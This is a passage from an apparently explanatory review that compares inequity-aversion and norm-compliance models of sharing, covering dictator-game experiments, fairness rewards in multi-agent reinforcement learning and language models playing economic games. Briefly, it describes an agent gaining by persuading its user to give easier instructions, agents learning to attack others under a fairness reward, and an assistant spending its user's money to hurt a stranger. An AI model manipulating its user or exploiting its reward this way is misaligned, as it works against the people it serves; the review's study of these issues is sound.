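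Juan-Bartroli reports that van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) estimated people's concern for others' payoffs together with the "what if everyone did this?" reasoning. The combined model fitted their data substantially better than a model with either motive alone, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But they inferred that reasoning from payoffs, so the result does not show how much measured appropriateness adds to what distributional preferences explain.

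Alger (2024), in *Norms and norm change*, uses the same two motives to explain how customs change. In her theory, people who reason strongly in this way act first, and people who do little of this reasoning follow if they are averse enough to inequity.

### Deriving the norm from forgone payoffs

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theory, mentioned earlier, measures a person's dissatisfaction with outcome x, when outcome c was also possible, as

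d(x, c) = max(u(c) − u(x), 0)

where u is the utility of the person's own money. Adding this up over all the possible outcomes and all the people gives the total dissatisfaction with x. The outcome with the lowest total gets a rating of 1, the one with the highest gets −1, and the others fall proportionally in between.

Suppose a dictator has $8 and a recipient has $4, and the dictator can give nothing, $2 or $4. A dictator who gives nothing has no better alternative, and so no dissatisfaction. The recipient has $4 but could have had $6 or $8, so the recipient's dissatisfaction is 2 + 4 = 6. The table shows the totals for this game and for one in which the dictator can also take $2 or $4.

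| Final division (dictator, recipient) | Dissatisfaction, giving only | Rating | Dissatisfaction, taking possible | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12, $0 | – | – | 20 | −1 |
| $10, $2 | – | – | 14 | 0.5 |
| $8, $4 | 6 | −1 | 12 | 1 |
| $6, $6 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 0.5 |
| $4, $8 | 6 | −1 | 20 | −1 |

Leaving the money alone goes from being one of the two worst choices to being the best, because the dictator now forgoes up to $4 by not taking, and the theory gives the dictator's dissatisfaction the same weight as the recipient's.

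The theory can also explain the results of an experiment by McCabe and others. A first player could end the game with 20 each or let a second player choose between 25 each and a division of 15 for the first player and 30 for the second. Of the second players who got to choose, 65 percent picked 25 each. When the first player had no decision to make, only 33 percent of second players picked 25 each.

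The second player had the same two options both times, so a preference over final payoffs predicts no difference. In the theory, total dissatisfaction is 10 higher with the unequal division than with the equal one when 20 each was possible, but only 5 higher when it was not. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov present this as support for their account, though second players might have wanted to reward the first player's trust.

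The theory predicts less accurately which action people consider best. In List's game with the $1 taking option, it predicts that a $2 gift, the midpoint of the range, will be rated most appropriate. Krupka and Weber's raters still gave the highest rating to $2.50, which makes the payoffs equal. Juan-Bartroli points out this discrepancy and cites other taking games in which raters also favoured the equal split. Raters thus seem to care about equality itself as well as the available alternatives.

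Wording is a bigger problem, because the basic theory has to give the same ratings to two descriptions of the same payoffs. The ownership weights help a little, because they make a person's dissatisfaction count for more if the money is theirs. If a dictator takes the word "steal" to mean that the recipient owns all the money, the most appropriate choice is to hand over everything.

This does not explain Capraro and Rand's results, where calling an option "more fair" or "more generous" changed choices without implying anything about ownership. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also insist that researchers must establish the weights separately from the behaviour they want to explain.

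The theory also implies that a norm-follower's choices can match an altruist's. In Andreoni and Miller's example with 60 tokens, if utility is money and the tokens are divisible, passing 40 minimizes total dissatisfaction, leaving 20 points for the student and 80 for the stranger. On each of Andreoni and Miller's budgets, the division that minimizes dissatisfaction also maximizes √(own payoff) + √(other's payoff). Someone who cared only about following this norm would therefore pass the consistency test perfectly, and an economist would conclude that they had stable altruistic preferences.

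### An experiment that could separate the motives

To estimate both weights, researchers would need to vary payoffs and appropriateness independently for the same people. Andreoni and Miller's budgets would be a good starting point. Each participant would face every budget twice, once deciding how many tokens to give to a stranger and once deciding how many to take from one. A separate group would rate how appropriate each action is in both versions.

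As in other payoff-equivalent games, differences between the two versions would help show how much people care about appropriateness. Changes in the price of giving would then show how much they care about the distribution, provided the analysis accounted for any effect of price on the ratings.

The experiment should also include games in which an equal split is not the most appropriate choice, for example because one person earned most of the money. In such games, the most appropriate choice would differ from the one an inequity-averse person prefers, which would avoid the correlation between norms and inequity aversion that is a problem in Krupka and Weber's data. Researchers could also add pairs of games like those in the employee experiment, in which the payoff consequences change but the appropriateness ratings barely do.

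Participants who saw both versions of a game might guess the study's purpose or try to appear consistent. Holding the sessions several weeks apart would reduce this problem, and researchers could check for it by comparing only the first version each person saw. They could also measure rule-following in a separate session. If γ is a stable trait, people who obey arbitrary rules should change their choices more than others do when the ratings change, but not when only the payoffs change.

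## How have the two models been built into artificial agents?

Researchers have built versions of both models into artificial agents, mostly by changing the reward the agents learn from. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a number, its reward, after each action, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to a higher total reward. A designer can therefore make an agent respond to inequality, or to a group's disapproval, by adding a term for it to the reward. Many newer agents run on language models, and it is still unclear whether their sharing more closely resembles distributional preferences or norm compliance.

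### Rewards that compare payoffs

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties into the reward. At each step, agent i receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the reward from the game itself, N is the number of agents and each sum runs over the other agents. The penalties compare running totals of past rewards, e, because agents earn at different moments, and whoever had just scored would otherwise look rich. The totals fade with time:

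eⱼ(now) = d · eⱼ(one step earlier) + rⱼ(now)

where d is a constant below 1.

The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β is not comparable to one from an ordinary dictator game, where someone with a β of 0.05 would give nothing, because the agent's penalty accumulates over time. Suppose d is 0.95 and an agent already ahead of everyone earns one more point. This adds 1 to the gap, and the addition shrinks by 5 percent per step, so the total penalty is β × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …), or 20β. When β is 0.05, the penalty is 1 point, which cancels the gain.

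Groups of five agents played two games on a grid. In Cleanup, apples worth one point each grow only if someone leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply, so each agent scores more by eating while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and never grow back in an area where the agents have eaten them all. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

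The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm, A3C, but maximized only their own reward, and they failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game. In Cleanup, agents averse to being ahead did much better, with two of the five consistently doing the cleaning, while aversion to being behind did not help. In Harvest, aversion to being ahead helped a little. Aversion to being behind helped much more, even when only one agent had it, because that agent fined the others for taking too much. However, the fines took away a large share of the group's gains.

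These results don't show that fairness itself makes groups succeed. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. The penalties seem to work partly as an early warning, because a learning agent otherwise struggles to connect an apple it eats now with a bare field much later. Agents averse to being ahead were also easy to exploit, so the method worked only when most of the group shared that aversion.

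The same researchers built three small games modelled on dictator experiments, with two agents in separate rooms. In the first, one agent had all the apples and could send uneaten ones to the other. In the second, the richer agent could give the other apples without losing any. In the third, the poorer agent could remove the richer one's apples without gaining any. Selfish agents neither gave nor removed apples. Agents averse to being ahead gave in the first two games, and agents averse to being behind removed apples in the third.

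The last two games are called Give and Take, but they do not offer the same final divisions, so they do not repeat Krupka and Weber's comparison. In that comparison, a well-trained agent would have no reason to treat the standard game and the bully game differently, because apart from timing, this reward depends only on who gets what.

### Rewards with a target angle

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation instead. Their agents compare the angle they observe with a target:

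θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U = own reward − w · |target angle − θ|

where w is the weight on missing the target. This differs from the utility function described earlier, which adds the two payoffs together with fixed weights. Here only their ratio matters for the penalty. An agent with 8 points when the others average 4 observes an angle of about 27°, and so does one with 80 points when the others average 40. An agent with a target of 45° wants equality, and one with a target of 90° wants the others to have everything. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° selfish, but by this formula such agents also lose utility when the others earn something.

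Each population had 30 agents, and five at a time played Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Every agent had the same target in some populations, while the targets varied around an average in others. The table shows the group's total reward and its equality score, which is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
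|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Populations in which every agent wanted the equal outcome almost never kept the river clean. Populations of pure altruists earned more, but a few agents collected most of the reward while the rest worked for them. The mixed populations had a higher median reward than the uniform ones (27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup).

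McKee and colleagues credit this to diversity, but their data can't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target. Mixed and uniform populations had only one average in common, 45°, and mixing the targets made little difference to total reward there. The most successful mixed populations in Cleanup averaged 75°, and the researchers trained no uniform population at that angle. A uniform population with strong but incomplete concern for others might have done just as well.

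### When the agents are unequal

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of reward with agents that started out unequal, unlike the laboratory participants Fehr and Schmidt had in mind. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5.

Both rewards had unintended effects. Under inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind whatever they did, and the penalties were so heavy that these agents stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. Under social value orientation, the low earners appeared to aim their beams at the high earners. A hit removed its target from the game for 25 steps, which narrowed the gap in rewards, so the fairness term rewarded agents for attacking others.

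The remedy that Demir and colleagues propose is to measure each agent against its own record before comparing it with anyone else:

rescaled e = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

Suppose a low earner and a high earner have running totals of 4 and 12 after collecting the same number of apples. With two agents and α = 5, the original formula subtracts 40 points from the low earner's reward for that step. Rescaling each total to that agent's own range removes the penalty if both agents are at the top of their ranges. The researchers also gave agents with more influence a larger penalty weight and let agents estimate distant agents' totals from the totals of nearby agents. The changes made both types more cooperative and removed the attacks on high earners. The reward is still distributional, but the designer now has to decide how much more to demand of some agents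 than others.

Other recent work extends the distributional approach. *SocialJax* (2025), which presents a set of test games, reports that agents had to share some of their rewards to do well in every game, and had to pool all their rewards in an open version of Harvest. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism and fairness in one reward and uses the inequity-averse agents from 2018 as a baseline. The original methods assume that every agent can see what the others earn, which is unrealistic for products from competing companies. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tries to get agents with the same kinds of preferences to cooperate without that information.

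### Rewards for enforcing a norm

A norm-based agent has to find out what its group considers appropriate. The agents that Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed learn this from punishment. Any agent can zap another one within range. Whenever one agent has that opportunity, every agent in the group learns what the first one saw and whether it fired. From these records, each agent trains a classifier that estimates p, the probability that the group would zap in a given situation. The agent then receives an extra reward:

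- +b if it zaps someone and p is at least 0.5
- −c if it zaps someone and p is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not zap

In the main experiments c was twice b. (The paper calls them β and α, but they have nothing to do with inequity aversion.)

Agents get the extra reward for punishing as the group does, not for obeying the norm. They learn to obey to avoid being zapped. The first zap freezes them for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes them for another 25 steps. In the terms of Krupka and Weber's model, the classifier gives a rough N, but γ applies only to punishing others. Obedience comes from m, the weight on the agent's own payoff. Unlike the human dictators who gave in secret, these agents would have no reason to obey a norm if nobody could punish them.

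The researchers used two games in which a group must agree on how to cooperate. In one, berries come in three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. The other game has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of them. The comparison agents were again A3C agents without the classifier or the extra reward.

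Groups of norm-learning agents earned more than the comparison groups in both games, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. In the berry game, the leading colour came to cover more than half of the field on average. The norm-learning agents zapped each other about as often as the comparison agents did in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so their higher earnings did not come from punishing less. They punished different behaviour, and were less likely to target agents that planted the leading colour than agents that planted nothing.

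Some groups settled on a norm of planting blue berries, which no agent preferred, because early chance events had led them to plant blue and punish those who did not. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in other games the method might select harmful or deeply unfair norms. The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning partway through training. When they let learning continue, the group's earnings rose early and then fell, possibly because the classifiers forgot how to classify behaviour that had died out. An agent with a frozen classifier can't learn that its group's norm has since changed.

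Agents whose classifiers learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than the comparison agents but worse than agents with access to every punishment. Recent language models seem to make poor use of that wider information about punishments. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated communities with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as a forbidden exit or an oddly shaped queue. A red cross appeared over anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps of learning, the model had to complete two errands without breaking it.

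| Agent | Success in a familiar layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 91% | 89% |
| Best human for each rule | 88% | 88% |

The human figure overstates typical human performance, since it uses only the best performance on each of 25 rules. Even so, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores shows that the main difficulty was learning the rule rather than following it. Models revised their beliefs mostly after breaking the rule themselves, less after seeing others punished, and hardly at all after seeing others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay away from members of other groups. It kept that belief through 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, until it was penalized for a move of its own.

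Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose acceptable actions and judge the actions of others. Its success rate on similar new rules rose from zero to 14 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

None of these experiments tests an inequity-averse agent against a norm-learning one in the same game. Both kinds of agent have played Cleanup, but under different rules. Each did better than the agents it was compared with, but those were only selfish agents or variants of its own kind.

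### Language models in dictator games

A language model has no visible term for fairness or appropriateness, so researchers have to infer its motives from its choices, as they do with people. The most informative comparison would test a language model on payoff-equivalent giving and taking games, or add List's taking option, but searches of recent preprints found no study that does either. It is therefore unknown whether inequity aversion or appropriateness ratings better fit models' choices.

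Some recent experiments use only the ordinary giving game. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) asks a language model how many of its 100 points it would give to a partner who has none. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) first shows the language model an example in which the dictator keeps $60 and gives $40, a strong hint about what answer is sensible. A generous answer in this game fits the distributional-preference and norm-compliance models equally well.

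Other studies fit a distributional formula to the choices. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used the ultimatum game to estimate Fehr and Schmidt's weights for Google's Gemma, and obtained an α of about 0.45 and a β of about 0.54. In people, α is usually larger than β. With a β above ½, the formula predicts an equal split in the dictator game.

Both estimates are open to doubt. The β estimate would be too high if Gemma made generous offers to avoid refusal. The study also reports that Gemma accepted any positive offer, but by Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with an α of 0.45 should refuse anything below about 24 percent of the money. The α estimate therefore fits Gemma's behaviour only if the smallest positive offer possible was around that size.

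*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also fits a utility function over outcomes, in which the weight on the payoff gap can be positive or negative, and allows for mistakes in acting on those preferences. But if different wording changed a model's choices, this approach could explain the shift in choices only as a mistake or as new preferences.

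Wording appears to matter. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, question whether earlier findings about models as dictators are robust, because many studies overlooked the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour) and the effect of small changes in wording. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used several equivalent versions of the dictator instructions and tested the effect of inducing sadness. Models that reason at length before answering gave more when "sad", as people tend to, while the effect on other models was weaker and less consistent. Fixed values of α and β can't explain that shift, since the payoffs were the same. The shift supports the norm model only if sadness makes keeping the money seem less appropriate.

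Two other designs change the wording but not the payoffs, and neither would separate the explanations. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model that it is either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision-maker before it divides $100. A model that gives more in the first case may only be following the assigned role. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) relabels the moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so that "defect" becomes exploiting the other person for personal gain. This is closer to the human experiments with moral labels, but the label could also change the model's prediction of what the other player will do, and both versions tell the model to maximize its own points.

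A related result suggests that some wording effects have little to do with appropriateness. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), models saw a default amount and then chose how many units, from 0 to 30, to take from a shared resource. They were less likely to follow the default when it was phrased as a permission. This held for all six defaults, including taking nothing and taking the amount that was best for the group. If the wording had changed what seemed right, its effect should have depended on whether the default was good for the group. The models seem to have responded to the form of the instruction, which is closer to a demand characteristic than to a norm.

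Researchers already have most of what they need for a better test. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) collected people's appropriateness ratings for dictator games in which the decider may be a language model. Its baseline estimates rise from −0.75 for giving nothing to 0.78 for giving 5, close to Krupka and Weber's −0.80 and 0.87. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) more directly studies how prompting models with norm utility changes their use of a community's beliefs.

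Researchers could easily add the bully game to such a study, because a model can play both versions thousands of times. However, those runs would not be equivalent to thousands of independent participants, and the model's training data may include the original experiment. To make it less likely that the model reproduces published results, researchers could use unfamiliar payoffs and an invented setting, and collect new ratings for it from people. They would also need to repeat each game in many neutral wordings, to check that the model's choices differ more between giving and taking than between equivalent instructions.

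## Which of the two models should an artificial agent copy?

Which model an agent should copy depends on its purpose. An agent that predicts people's behaviour needs both. One that has to act as people expect needs measured norms more than a formula for how people weigh inequality. A designer cannot use either model to determine how an agent ought to share.

### The case for appropriateness

The argument for copying norm-dependent utility rests on the finding that people judge actions as well as outcomes. If an agent's reward depends only on final payoffs, its reward is the same for giving and taking when they lead to the same division, so it will sometimes act in ways that people find inappropriate.

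Suppose an agent has $10 to divide, and its utility is its own payoff minus one-eighth of the squared payoff gap. Its utility is highest when it keeps $6 and leaves $4, which gives 6 − 2²/8 = 5.5. The agent reaches this division by giving $4 in Krupka and Weber's standard game and by taking $1 in their bully game. Their raters scored giving $4 as slightly appropriate (0.14) and taking $1 as slightly inappropriate (−0.09), although the same rule produces both actions.

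The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent with a stronger aversion to inequality would split equally in both games, which raters considered the best choice each time. A norm-following agent can also behave badly. If γ is 2.9 times m, it splits equally in the bully game but keeps all $10 in the standard game, the choice raters liked least. If γ is above about 3 times m, it splits equally in both. So the two agents behave identically in these games if the designer makes each concern strong enough. The choice of model matters more when the agent should keep some advantage for its user, or when an equal split is not the most appropriate division.

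Some norm-based formulas can also fail to distinguish giving from taking. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* describes one in which a person loses utility according to the squared shortfall from a single ideal level of cooperation. If a designer sets that ideal at half the money in every version of the game, utility again depends only on how the money is divided. To make the distinction, the agent needs ratings for the actions in each version.

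### The case for inequity aversion

An inequity-averse agent doesn't need ratings of what people consider appropriate. Its formula gives the same answer however the same payoffs are described, and adding a new option or an excuse does not make it selfish.

The two models can lead to different choices when an agent can leave the dictator game for free. With γ at 4 times m, a norm-following agent splits $10 equally in the ordinary game. But raters scored leaving with the $10 at only −0.07. If m is 1 and the other ratings stay the same, leaving is worth 10 − 0.28 = 9.72 and splitting equally is worth 5 + 3.48 = 8.48, so the agent leaves. An inequity-averse agent with β = 0.7 stays and shares, because it gets 5 from splitting equally and 3 from keeping everything, whether it stays or leaves.

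*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a general version of this problem. An agent that adds up its rewards across contexts gains by moving into contexts with higher rewards, for example by persuading its user to give it easier instructions. A norm-following agent could gain in the same way by getting its user to describe a decision in words that make selfishness seem acceptable. The paper suggests agents that rank their options within a context but have no preference between contexts, though it says it is unclear how to build such agents at scale.

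Inequity aversion keeps an agent from using excuses not to share only if the designer applies it carefully. The agent above stays in the game only if its formula still counts the recipient after the agent has left. A language model also has to work out the payoffs from a description, so its choices may depend on the wording even if its designers trained it on a formula that does not.

The formula also needs payoffs that can be compared. If one person gets money and another gets a day off, the payoff gap can't be calculated until someone puts a price on the day. An assistant's "own payoff" would presumably be its user's, and a high α would then make it spend the user's money to make a richer stranger poorer. A designer could avoid that by setting α to zero.

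The formula also ignores who earned the money, which is a harder problem. If one person earned $8 and another $2, an agent that minimizes the gap will take $3 from the first and give it to the second. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people sharing a cake. Depending on the context, it may seem fair to cut it in half, to let one person cut and the other choose, to give more to the more deserving, or to give less to whoever is on a diet. Fehr and Schmidt's formula favours equal shares in every case.

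### From how people behave to how agents should behave

The experiments show how people divide money and how they judge the way others divide it, but it does not follow that a machine should do the same. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker argue in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what is right. For instance, lying would not be ethical just because few people told the truth.

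A designer could fill the gap with the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reply that human behaviour includes some cheating, and that people do not want to have the values they observe in others. In the dictator game, for example, most dictators keep more than half the money, and most raters call that inappropriate when the gift is small. An agent that copied the dictators would copy behaviour that people themselves condemn.

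Copying the ratings instead of the choices avoids that problem, but ratings are still facts about opinion, and a majority can be wrong. Kim and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote. They prefer to "anchor" a machine to ethical principles and use observation only for the facts needed to apply them. One of their principles is that a reason for acting must still make sense if everyone with the same reason acted on it. A thief who steals a watch because the shop is unguarded fails this test, because the shop would add security if everyone did the same. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) again call for combining ethical reasoning with observation.

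Under this proposal, people would still disagree about which principles to choose. Equality, reward for effort and the largest total can each be defended as fair, but they lead to different divisions. Inequity aversion has the same difficulty. Inferring that an agent should dislike inequality because people do is as doubtful as inferring that it should follow norms because people do. A designer could instead choose inequity aversion on the grounds that equality is right, but the experiments would then be irrelevant to that choice.

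Three aims are therefore worth keeping apart: predicting people, acting as people expect, and acting well.

To predict people's choices, an agent should represent people as they are, including how much they care about money. Suppose an assistant sees its user keep all $10 in the standard game and split equally in the bully game. If it assumes that only outcomes matter, the two choices contradict each other, and it would best explain them by inferring that the user hardly cares how the money is divided. An assistant that also considers appropriateness could explain both as the choices of a consistent person whose γ is about 2.9 times m. But it would need payoff terms too, because inequity aversion predicted effort better than ratings did in the experiment with employees and co-workers.

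If an agent is meant to act as people expect, it should follow the standards people apply to it rather than reproduce people's typical lapses. Researchers have to measure these standards separately, because they may differ from the ones people apply to each other. If the agent is meant to act well, and not only as expected, the standards themselves also need to be justified.

### What people expect of a language model

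*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* used the Krupka-Weber task to compare norms for people and machines. In the first experiment, 1,153 British adults rated every possible gift in a £10 dictator game. About half rated gifts from a human dictator, and the others rated gifts from a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

| Gift | Average rating, human dictator | Average rating, model as dictator |
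|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| £2 | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Raters considered the equal split most appropriate for both people and models, but they judged every gift from £0 to £7 significantly less appropriate when it came from a model. The researchers conclude that people expect more equitable offers from models. The ratings don't clearly support this, because the equal split was rated 0.20 lower for a model than for a person, twice the drop for giving nothing. A norm-following agent responds to differences between ratings. Moving from giving nothing to an equal split raises appropriateness by 1.53 for a person and 1.43 for a model, so the model has slightly less reason to share equally. The lower ratings may partly reflect dislike of letting a model decide at all, but raters were not asked about this.

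Raters disagreed more about extreme generosity. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over all £10 when the dictator was a model, although the average rating for that choice did not differ significantly after correction for multiple tests. Some raters may have thought a machine has no use for money. The instructions encouraged this view by saying the model itself would receive the £10. The results are therefore a poor guide to how an assistant should divide its user's money.

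In the second experiment, 1,505 American adults rated how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in a $10 ultimatum game. They judged rejections by a model deciding on a person's behalf much as they judged rejections by a person (p = 0.17 across all offers). So people seem willing to let a model turn down unfair offers for them.

Raters were no more tolerant of rejecting a low offer from a model than one from a person, but they found it more appropriate to reject an offer of $6 or more if it came from a model, by 0.12 to 0.17 points. They still considered these rejections inappropriate on average, rating the rejection of all $10 at −0.41 when a model offered it and −0.58 when a person did.

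The researchers suggest that people object to a model being too generous at the expense of the person it represents. But rejecting the offer doesn't help that person, who then gets nothing. Raters might instead have taken a very generous offer for a mistake, or felt less obliged to be polite to a machine. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Ratings may also fail to predict how people treat models. According to the same study, Borthakur and others found in 2025 that people rejected low offers from an AI system more often than low offers from a person, but rejected high offers from the AI system less often. Neither difference matches the ratings, though their experiment used a repeated game, which may explain part of the mismatch.

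### Norms without a utility function

Leibo and colleagues think appropriateness should guide AI systems, but they do not recommend a norm-dependent utility function. In their theory, people decide much as a language model continues a text. People act as if they were asking themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. They learn the answers partly from norms, which Leibo and colleagues define by the approval and disapproval a community habitually expresses. A dictator who reads "steal" would then recognize a different situation from one who reads "give", without calculating any utility.

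Leibo and colleagues accept that utility theories can account for the same facts, but argue that their own theory is simpler because it needs no reward function. They also point out that a sufficiently capable text predictor, told that its goal is to maximize a score, would choose the same action as a maximizer. This flexibility makes the theory less useful for choosing between the two models, because the same predictor could imitate an inequity-averse person or a norm-follower, depending on what it had learned and what it took its role to be.

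Their practical advice is more definite. They would prefer many AI systems that different communities can adapt to one system with a single standard of behaviour. They reject the search for one set of values that everyone shares because they think societies survive lasting disagreement through laws, courts and other ways of settling conflicts. Under this approach, an agent that bargains for its user might follow different sharing norms from one that mediates between two people.

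The main objection to copying norm compliance is that a community's norms can be bad, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. People once considered slavery appropriate, and women still do more than their share of necessary but unrewarding work because others expect it of them. The theory therefore supports following norms as a way to act as people expect, but it leaves open whether acting that way is good.

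Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences come from values and norms, and that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. In their view, a good assistant respects other people's values as well as its user's, and may refuse to harm someone on the user's behalf. They would allow a single numerical reward in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. That exception might cover dividing $10, but not the whole job of a general assistant.

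They also observe that the usual way of training language models on human feedback already relies on such judgements. The people who compare a model's answers mostly judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally enjoy. Such training therefore resembles learning N more than estimating α and β.

Later papers accept much of this criticism of preferences but raise further problems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training data captures people's judgements at one moment, while users and the world keep changing. Appropriateness ratings go out of date in the same way. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that a ranking of options contains no reasons, which is also true of N. Krupka and Weber's rating of −0.67 for taking $3 does not show whether people object to the loss, the unequal result or the interference with someone's property,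 so an agent cannot tell from the number how to treat a new case.

*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, supports respect for many values but gives priority to a fixed minimum standard. Every AI system would have to meet that standard, even though it would rule out many preferences people have. This answers the objection about bad norms only if people can agree on the standard or someone has the authority to set it without agreement.

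### A reward with both terms

A designer could combine the two models by taking the agent's own payoff, subtracting the penalties for inequality and adding γN. The weights cannot come from two separate experiments, because N already reflects a taste for equality. If each weight came from a model that left out the other motive, the combined reward would count some of the same concern twice. Suppose m is 1, β is 0.3 and γ is 2. In the standard game, an agent with only one of the two terms, the inequality penalty or the norm term, keeps everything. With both terms, keeping everything is worth 10 − 3 − 1.6 = 5.4 and splitting equally is worth 5 + 1.74 = 6.74, so the agent shares.

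To predict people, researchers could estimate all the weights together from choices in games that vary payoffs and appropriateness independently. Those choices would be the wrong data for an agent that should act as people expect, because they partly reflect people's own selfishness. For that agent, researchers could instead describe two things it might do and ask users, recipients and outsiders which it should choose.

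Some of these pairs should set equality against appropriateness. For example, a model could take $3 from someone who earned $8 to equalize two people's payoffs, or leave the earnings alone. Varying the amounts would show how much inequality people accept to avoid an inappropriate action, and so how large γ should be relative to β. Other pairs would set the user's gain against a stranger's loss, to find the weight on the user's money. The comparisons should cover small and large stakes, since Krupka and Weber's weights from $10 games would predict almost no equal splits of $100. If the agent is supposed to act well, people's answers are evidence about their moral views, but someone still has to argue that those views are right.

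A minimum standard would avoid some of these weights. A designer could apply the idea in *Position* to sharing by forbidding any action with an appropriateness rating below zero and letting the agent choose whichever remaining action is best for its user, although the standard that *Position* proposes is not a set of such ratings. On Krupka and Weber's ratings, the agent would give $4 in the standard game and leave the equal division unchanged in the bully game. It could not take the free exit, or give nothing in List's game when taking is possible. The rule would also work at higher stakes if people judge shares of the money rather than amounts. However, several of these ratings are close to zero, including −0.07 for the exit, −0.09 for taking $1 and −0.03 for a model that gives £4, so a slightly different sample of raters could change what the agent is allowed to do.
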